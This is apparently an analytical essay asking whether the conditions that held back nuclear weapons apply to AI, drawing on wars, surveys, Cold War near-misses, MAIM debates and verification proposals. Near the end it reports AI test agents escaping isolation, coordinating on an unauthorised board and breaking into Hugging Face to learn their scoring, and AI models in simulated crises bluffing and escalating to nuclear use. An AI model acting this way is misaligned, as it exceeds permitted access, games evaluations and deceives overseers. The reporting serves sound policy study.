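| Pakistan on India, 1999 | Occupied heights on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir | India retook most of them without sending its army across the line |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | India struck targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir | Both sides used missiles and drones for four days, then agreed to a ceasefire |
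| Ukraine on Russia, June 2025 | Attacked nuclear-capable bombers with drones smuggled in on lorries | Russia continued its conventional war |
| Iran on Israel, 2024 and 2025 | Fired hundreds of missiles and drones | Israel replied with conventional air strikes |

Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 counts against the view that nuclear weapons deter all serious attacks. But Egypt's army did not try to reach Israel's cities. Fear of the bomb could explain this, and so could the range of Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles, beyond which its troops had little protection from the Israeli air force. Israel had never admitted having nuclear weapons. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to an Israeli minister, later said that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration and that the prime minister, Golda Meir, had refused.

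Argentina's leaders had little reason to fear a nuclear reply over the Falkland Islands, which had about 1,800 inhabitants. In the inequality p × C > B, the harm from a nuclear reply (C) was enormous, but its probability (p) was close to zero. The British government confirmed in 2003 that some of its ships had sailed south with nuclear depth charges aboard, but Britain fought the war without using them. Britain can't have held back for fear of an Argentine bomb, because Argentina didn't have one. The nuclear taboo or concern for reputation could explain its restraint, but so could a lack of need, since Britain won.

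Kargil is the hardest of these cases to interpret. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons the year before, which did not stop Pakistan from attacking. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, argues that nuclear deterrence best explains why the fighting stayed limited. Bailo and Goldsmith set out two specialists' opposing accounts of why Indian troops stayed on their own side of the Line of Control. S. Paul Kapur quotes the Indian army chief, V. P. Malik, who said the government wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly replies that foreign opinion could not have held India back when the public was angry and an election was coming, so the reason must have been Pakistan's bomb. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can settle the disagreement.

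In 2025 India was less cautious. Its missiles hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, and Daryl Kimball says in an editorial for the Arms Control Association that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons. The details are disputed, and India denied striking the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is thought to store nuclear weapons. Waltz expected caution to grow, but the leaders of both countries accepted more risk in 2025 than India's leaders did in 1999. A supporter of Waltz could still point out that the fighting stopped after four days.

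The Ukrainian attack is the most striking, because a country without nuclear weapons deliberately destroyed part of another country's nuclear force. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps half of those. Russia's published doctrine allowed a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its ability to retaliate, but most of its warheads were on missiles and submarines, so the raid did not come close to disarming it. Ukraine evidently judged that Russia would not respond with nuclear weapons. Since Ukraine could not retaliate in kind, something else must have restrained Russia, such as fear of an American response, objections from China, a shortage of useful targets or the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

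R, the value of holding back, was low for Iran in June 2025, because Israel was already bombing its nuclear and military sites and would have continued whether or not Iran fired. Iran's missiles killed about thirty people in Israel. In April 2024, by contrast, Iran had given Israel and its allies enough warning to shoot down nearly everything it fired.

These attacks count against any claim that the bomb prevents war in general. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that it prevents attempts to conquer its owner, because most of the attackers had much smaller aims. A list of attacks is also a biased sample, because nobody can list the ones that governments considered and abandoned out of fear.

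### What people say in surveys

The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that American support for the atomic bombings of Japan fell from 85 per cent just after the war to 45 per cent in 2015. The decline suggests a spreading taboo against using nuclear weapons, but it might only mean that people no longer feel the pressures of 1945.

In the 2013 survey experiment *Atomic Aversion*, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a fictional present-day scenario in which terrorists were building a nuclear weapon in a Syrian laboratory, and asked whether they preferred a conventional or a nuclear strike on it. Different respondents saw different chances of success. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. If people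 held a real taboo, their preferences should not depend so much on the odds of success.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) recreated Truman's situation in 1945 with Iran in place of Japan (Stanford News, 2017). The United States could continue a ground war in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. Sagan said at a talk that 60 per cent of respondents approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). When the civilian death toll was raised to two million, almost 60 per cent still approved.

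Paul's explanation, that leaders fear for their country's reputation, depends more on opinion abroad. Schwartz (2024) quotes an American policy paper from 1950, which predicted that the American public would rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union but that a larger share of people in allied countries would doubt that it was just. Results published in Lawfare from experiments in the United States and India cast doubt on this kind of prediction. People were as willing to support a nuclear attack by an ally or partner as one by their own government, and support ranged from 37 to 54 per cent. If that holds more widely, a country that used the bomb might lose less goodwill among its allies and partners than its leaders expect.

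None of the targets in those experiments had nuclear weapons, and neither did Iran or the terrorists in the earlier ones, so the surveys can't show whether people would accept the risk of nuclear retaliation.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that respondents are reacting to fictitious events without real political stakes. They ran their own experiment before the 2016 presidential election, using real statements by Donald Trump about nuclear weapons. Answers also depend on the other questions in the survey. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran part of the Iran survey, respondents were less willing to approve the bombing if they first had to consider whether it was legal or ethical.

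Members of the public don't decide whether to use the bomb, and the officials who would advise on it may feel differently. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of American war games from 1958 to 1972, in which officials and military officers played the leaders of countries in a crisis. He found that the players were widely reluctant to use nuclear weapons. His evidence is closer to Tannenwald's, which comes from government meetings. After the Iran survey appeared, she told Washington Monthly that the most important restraint is that "we think of them as different from conventional weapons". Goddard and Larkin accept that the surveys have produced an impressive body of evidence, but think the theory behind them is too weak to predict how restraint will develop.

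The surveys seriously weaken one version of the taboo, in which public horror would stop a president from using the bomb. In a war that was killing thousands of Americans, most voters might support a president who wanted to use it against a defenceless enemy. Restraint would then depend on the scruples of a few officials, or on their fear of what other governments would do.

### The submarine B-59

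On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers were hunting a Soviet submarine, B-59, in the Atlantic, unaware that one of its torpedoes had a nuclear warhead. They dropped small practice explosives to signal it to surface. The Americans had sent Moscow a description of this signal, but the submarine's crew had been out of contact with Moscow and apparently never received it. The submarine's batteries were running down, and the temperature in parts of it was above 45°C.

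Most of what people know about the next few hours comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board and whose account became widely known in 2002. He remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouting that the war might already have started and ordering his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. After talking to Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and to the boat's political officer, Savitsky calmed down and brought the submarine to the surface.

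Orlov's account does not include the vote from the popular version, in which three officers had to agree to fire the torpedo and only Arkhipov voted no. Another Soviet submarine captain doubted that Savitsky had given the order. Arkhipov said in 1997 that the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired in a way that looked like an attack. The surviving officers disagreed about whether they could have used the torpedo without permission from Moscow.

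Even the cautious version of the episode supports the luck explanation. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both trying to end the crisis, probably in large part because they feared retaliation. But neither leader could speak to Savitsky, and Arkhipov might easily have been on one of the other three submarines sent with B-59. A nuclear attack on an American warship might not have led to the destruction of cities, but Kennedy would have had to decide how to respond while Soviet missiles were still in Cuba.

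### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

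Petrov told his superiors the alarm was false. He later explained that he didn't think anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and that he distrusted the new satellite system, but he admitted he had not been certain. Ground radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, found nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

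Petrov, whom many people credit with preventing a nuclear war, had no authority to launch missiles. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, the general staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would still have had to decide what to do. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, argues that they would not have launched on a satellite alarm alone. Russia's mission to the United Nations said much the same in 2006, though it had an interest in making the system sound safe.

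If Podvig is right, several safeguards were still in place behind Petrov, so his false alarm is weaker evidence that luck prevented nuclear war than the incident with Savitsky's torpedo. Suppose the radar crews, the general staff and Andropov would each have caught the mistake nine times out of ten. If they acted independently, all three would have missed it once in a thousand times. But they would not have been fully independent. A general who had just heard from Petrov that missiles were coming would be more likely to believe an ambiguous radar signal, and Andropov already feared an American surprise attack.

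## Whether artificial intelligence resembles the weapons that were held back

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials repeatedly compared Vietnam to Korea in 1965, when they were deciding whether to send troops. The comparison suggested that American troops could save South Vietnam, and that attacking the North too hard would bring in China, as it had in 1950. But North Korea had sent a regular army across a border, while many of the fighters in South Vietnam were guerrillas who already lived there.

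Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught officials at Harvard how to use history. In their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*, they suggested that officials write down how two cases are alike and how they differ before relying on a comparison between them. The officials then have to decide which items on the list bear on the conclusion, because most usually don't.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often note that both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. They also note that AI is software, that private companies build most of it, and that governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Some of these points are very important for drafting export controls, but few help explain why a leader would choose not to use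 a weapon that was available and usable.

The five conditions of restraint are a better list for that purpose. Whether AI meets them depends on which kind of AI people mean, since the targeting software that Karp sells has little in common with the superintelligence that Yudkowsky fears.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons, between the largest powers | AI already in use | An attempt to build superintelligence |
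|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides vulnerable | Yes | Unequally | Disputed |
| Distinct act | Yes | No | Partly |
| Visible breach | Yes | Rarely | Disputed |
| Little gain | Yes, if the enemy can retaliate | No | Disputed |
| Human control | Mostly | Partly | Doubtful |

### Shared danger and one-sided advantage

The AI that armies already use creates little mutual vulnerability of its own. An army hopes for a one-sided fight, like Kitchener's at Omdurman, when its software finds targets faster than the enemy's. If that army still doesn't dare to attack a nuclear power, it is because of that power's missiles.

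Superintelligence is harder to classify, because its builders might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to compare the two dangers. In its model, a moratorium serves each state's own interest if leaders think that losing control would be harmful enough. The paper cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Sceptics of a moratorium point to Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion.

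Even a danger that everyone recognises may not restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race to build human-level AI with a nuclear standoff. A country considering a surprise nuclear attack would gain V if it destroyed the enemy's arsenal and suffer damage D if it failed, and the attack would cost it I either way. If π is the chance of success, attacking makes sense only when

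π × V − (1 − π) × D − I > 0

which is the same as V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

Suppose that I is 10 and D is 1,000. If the attack has a 50% chance of success, victory must be worth more than 1,020 to justify the attack. If the enemy protects its missiles well enough to cut that chance to 10%, victory must be worth more than 9,100, and doubling D raises that threshold to 18,100. In this model, more terrible weapons make an attack less attractive, as Nobel hoped. The country can also avoid the danger by not attacking, because an enemy that only wants to deter will leave it alone.

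A country that stays out of an AI race has no second strike if its rival wins and keeps control of the system. If the rival loses control, both countries suffer the same disaster. Suppose the rival will build the system regardless, with a chance r of losing control and causing a disaster with loss D. The country that stays out then faces an expected loss of r × D. If joining the race doesn't change r, the disaster, however terrible it is, can't affect the country's choice, because the expected loss from it is the same either way.

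The danger is a reason for restraint if racing increases it. If competition leads builders to cut corners on safety and raises r from 10 to 20 per cent, joining the race adds an expected loss of 0.1 × D, which is enormous when D is extinction. The danger is also a reason for restraint if one country's restraint persuades the other to stop. But in a nuclear standoff each country can improve its chances of survival by not firing first, whereas in an AI race it may need an agreement with its rival.

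RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller want to make coming second in the AI race less dangerous. Their paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), draws on the developments that made the Cold War more stable and recommends making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes resilience and mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A government that expected to survive losing the race would have less reason to join it or to attack the leader. Neither proposal helps much if the winner's advantage is as large as Hendrycks and his co-authors fear.

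### No single act of use

It is much harder to tell when somebody uses AI than when somebody sets off a nuclear bomb or releases a cloud of chlorine, as at Ypres. A company trains a model, lets its staff use it, sells access to it, and improves it while customers are using it. Maven was already supplying data for airstrikes in the Iran war of 2026, and War on the Rocks reported that June that the Pentagon had used AI there most notably for intelligence analysis and planning. Iran could see the missiles but could not tell which ones a human analyst would have aimed differently.

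Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine, rather than a weapon. Its most common uses, they say, will probably be commercial. On that view, a rule against using AI would be as hard to state as a rule against using engines in war.

Releasing a model may be the more important act. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that the harm comes later, when people use a released model for malicious purposes. She quotes two other writers who think nuclear weapons have no counterpart to such a release. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it on dangerous data. The company can't take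 back the copies, whereas a government that has fired one nuclear weapon can still keep the rest in storage.

The release of an AI system is at least a definite event that a government could forbid. But a ban on release would not cover the projects that rival governments fear most, because a company or an army could keep those entirely private.

### Whether a rival could see it coming

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone knows what would trigger a response and can see the missiles coming. They doubt that either is true of MAIM, the arrangement in which states expect rivals to sabotage any attempt at AI dominance.

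Jason Ross Arnold explains in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) why it is hard for rivals to observe each other's progress toward superintelligence. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and not be visible from outside. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost far less than American ones. Progress may also come in bursts that end before a rival understands them. At least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites, work on the most advanced models, and spies would have to watch them all. Spying can also add to the danger, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

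Because of these difficulties, a government might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and concluding that it is racing ahead.

Some invented numbers show how common false alarms could be. Suppose a rival runs a dangerous project in one year out of twenty. Its enemy's spies recognise the danger nine times out of ten, but they also raise the alarm in one harmless year out of ten. Over 200 years they would raise 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be false. Waiting for better evidence would reduce false alarms, but a government that fears a sudden breakthrough may think it can't wait. Its rival, knowing this, may decide to attack first.

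Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race for superintelligence, and that MAIM at least includes inspections and regular talks to reduce mistakes. They also say that security at most laboratories is so lax that well-resourced states can get at their information. That may make spying easier for now, but it would get harder as laboratories improved their security, and a breakthrough could still come from a laboratory that nobody was watching.

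#### Where the threshold lies

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that deterrence requires a clearly communicated line and a credible commitment to respond when somebody crosses it, and that MAIM as proposed doesn't meet the necessary conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named a line, the intelligence recursion, which they define as fully autonomous AI research. Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months or years.

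But companies could approach full autonomy gradually. If AI systems did half of a laboratory's research one year and nine-tenths the next, each step would look much like the last. Schelling thought "no gas" worked as a rule because nobody had to argue about how much gas was too much. A rule against full autonomy would lead to that kind of argument, and each government would tend to think its own laboratories still complied.

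Hendrycks and Khoja think vague lines can deter anyway. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. But rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons, and a national blackout would be obvious, even if nobody knows in advance how bad it must be to bring a nuclear reply. The legal comparison is also weak, because courts settle what "reasonable" means and none could decide whether a Chinese laboratory's research was autonomous enough to justify an attack.

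#### Whether sabotage would deter or provoke

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a government, because it would lose roughly as much by giving up its project as it would to sabotage.

Their objection is strongest once a project is under way. The simple inequality for MAIM assumed that a state could avoid losing the money it had spent, C, by staying out. A state that has already spent the money loses it by stopping. If sabotage succeeds with probability p and a finished project is worth B, then carrying on is better than stopping by

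(1 − p) × (B + C)

which is above zero unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If B is 9, C is 1 and p is 90 per cent, carrying on is worth nothing on average, but stopping is worth −1. The threat can still work on a state that hasn't started. To stop one that has, saboteurs would have to threaten something besides the project, and that brings them closer to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if a rival carries on. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings and minor sabotage, other governments would at least know its intentions. They also doubt that any state would carry on despite the threat.

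Rehman and colleagues also call the threat unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the danger to everyone else comes from the attempt at total dominance. They warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or copying the leader. In their view, MAIM directs existing pressure into smaller, more predictable steps.

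That defence assumes that governments would attack anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that few people now think of building a large model as an act of war. They expect attitudes to change, and want governments to become more alert to such projects and more willing to accept sabotage of them. If they succeed, they may help create the danger that MAIM is supposed to manage, though an agreed set of steps is better than none if governments would have reached the same conclusion on their own.

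MAIM may also not last long. Algorithms could become efficient enough to make big data centres unnecessary, or developers could spread the work over many small sites. Hendrycks and Khoja need it to last only for some years, until states can agree on inspections that work better than spying. They also say that the comparison with nuclear deterrence was a teaching device and that sabotage is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A reader can therefore accept or reject their argument without deciding whether AI resembles the bomb.

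### What AI is worth to its owner

A nuclear missile can give its owner most of its benefit while it sits unfired in a silo, because the enemy knows it is there. Most AI is useful only when somebody runs it. A company that never used its best model would lose the money it spent on training, and an army that did the same would get no better at finding targets.

The benefits of AI also increase gradually. Horowitz and Kahn observe that even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, so having one matters more than how good it is. AI is more like aircraft carriers or machine guns, which are worth more the better they are. The owners of such a technology have a reason to keep improving it and no obvious point at which to stop. Commanders kept gas in storage in the Second World War largely because they had learned that it would achieve little, whereas companies and armies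 that use AI are mostly learning that it is useful.

This also makes the technology hard to withhold from others. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium, which few countries can produce. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, most of the best of which are made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC, with machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn think this control is temporary. Smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to learn to make their own. Export controls may delay rivals, but the country imposing them still has to decide how to use that time.

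People who fear superintelligence could accept all of this about the AI that exists today. They claim that at some point the next improvement would have negative value, because its builders would lose control of it. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might bring a sudden, lasting advantage to whoever built it first, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. If the danger is real, the smooth rise in value makes it worse, because a government that has benefited from ten improvements will find it hard to believe that the eleventh would kill everyone.

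### Whether humans would stay in control

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

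Payne also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. The program told only that model about the mistake.

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons | 95% of games |
| At least one side threatened or began strategic nuclear attacks | 76% of games |
| A model launched an all-out nuclear attack | 3 times, 2 of them because of the accident rule |
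| The opponent backed down a step after a nuclear-level action | 25% of the time |
| A model chose any of the eight concessions, from minimal to total | Never |

Claude and Gemini mostly discussed nuclear weapons as tools. GPT-5.2 tried to limit strikes to military targets but never expressed horror at using nuclear weapons. Payne suggests that the nuclear taboo may depend partly on a fear the models don't feel. This fits Tannenwald's account, in which something besides calculation restrained American leaders, but it also fits the view that leaders have simply been afraid for themselves.

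Some results also bear on the argument about credibility. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side usually believed the other's threats, yet they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. GPT-5.2 appeared cautious in open-ended games and lost every one against the other models, because its opponents learned to rely on its restraint. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use every time and won three-quarters of them.

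The rules probably account for some of this aggression. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, a large enough lead won the game, and nobody had to live with the destruction afterwards. Payne also gave one leader a record of dramatic gestures and a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. But the rules can't explain everything, because two copies of GPT-5.2 played one crisis for forty turns without going beyond nuclear threats. No people played the game for comparison, although the officials in Pauly's Cold War games were widely reluctant to use the bomb. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm conclusions about all his findings, and that the newer models that would soon replace these three might behave differently.

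Nobody proposes to let such models launch missiles. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in decisions to launch nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the agreement was easy because neither leader would have considered giving up the decision. Politicians are unlikely to let a machine decide when to start a nuclear war, just as they don't let one choose Supreme Court judges.

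That argument is convincing about the final order but less so about the advice that leads to it. Payne expects armed forces to use AI increasingly to select targets and judge how an enemy will respond. A president who makes every decision personally may still rely on an assessment from a model that has never recommended a concession. Deterrence also gives governments a reason to give machines more control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems seemed more credible because humans had less control over them. Kahn came up with the idea of a doomsday machine to warn against this temptation.

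#### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

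Armies that held back gas could keep the shells in central stores and punish any officer who used them without orders, and the shells could not act on their own. The threat of retaliation works on people who decide whether to attack, but nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face. In this respect the incident is closer to the case of the Soviet submarine B-59 than to Waltz's account of careful rulers.

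A break-in at a software platform is far less serious than a war, and investigators reconstructed much of what happened. But a government that found a rival's agents in its military networks might not know whether anyone had sent them, and might not have a month to investigate.

### How one developer held back a model

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. That month the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better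 at finding flaws.

Anthropic held back a powerful system that it could have sold more widely. But it had already built the model, some organisations were using it from the start, and the general public had a similar one about two months later. Concern about what criminals might do with the model, perhaps together with concern for the company's reputation, is a more obvious explanation for the delay than retaliation or futility. Nobody had threatened to retaliate against Anthropic, and the model was far from useless.

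The restriction may have served its purpose if defenders used the two months to repair their software. That would be a success for staged release, in which a few users get a technology before everyone else, but it offers little support for the idea that a terrible enough technology will stay unused. One decision by one company is also a very small sample. A company that had less cautious managers, or that was about to be overtaken by a competitor, might have waited less.

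### What nuclear history can still teach

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons have political influence. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks such comparisons are misdirecting policy, but she finds one useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can likewise decide whether to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed laws to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. A country could place similar limits on AI companies without assuming that fear will stop anyone from releasing a model.

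Horowitz and Kahn object to copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to govern AI. They describe the system it belongs to as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. They would rather copy the bodies that approve medicines, set aviation standards or coordinate telecommunications. A RAND report that compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering emphasises the difference between governing physical and non-physical things.

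These criticisms are mostly about copying an institution whole. Hatz found that researchers also use nuclear history in ways that don't require AI to be much like the bomb, such as learning what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and they expect rivals to distrust any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Toby Ord draws a different warning from the Soviet spies who got into the wartime bomb project. A laboratory that relies on secrecy to keep its lead, and plans to leave its safety work until the last moment, may find its rivals close behind.

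Past proposals can also make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered giving up control of nuclear technology to an international body, an idea that would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, whose shock people often credit for this openness, but Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* cautions that the bombings alone didn't persuade leaders to stop the weapons from spreading.

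Some of the researchers in Hatz's review want AI developers to show in advance that their risks are below a fixed limit, as operators of nuclear power stations must. A national regulator could require this without waiting for a treaty. LaRoche and Panda (2026) similarly argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

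*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, defends broader lessons from arms control, including the way treaties helped to stigmatise nuclear weapons. Here the study of institutions comes closest to the older claim about terror, because a treaty can strengthen revulsion. But people most easily stigmatise things they can name and avoid completely. Most people would find it hard to feel the same revulsion at a translation program, or even a targeting program, as at a nuclear explosion.

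Verification is the most promising subject for comparison. The chips that train large models are physical objects kept in large buildings. Mauricio Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, argues that if inspectors concentrated on this hardware, checking an AI treaty could be about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. Data centres would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and a joint office would compare them with lists of chips.

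Daley takes his main warning from the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. These numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept and how much it feared that inspectors would spy, rather than any scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. AI inspections would raise the same fear of spying, because the records that prove a training run is harmless may also reveal how a company trains its models, and better tools for analysing those records would reveal more about both.

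Daley calls his comparison "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A country that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly has no such reason to accept limits. Inspections wouldn't provide that reason, though they can show two governments that each is keeping an agreement.
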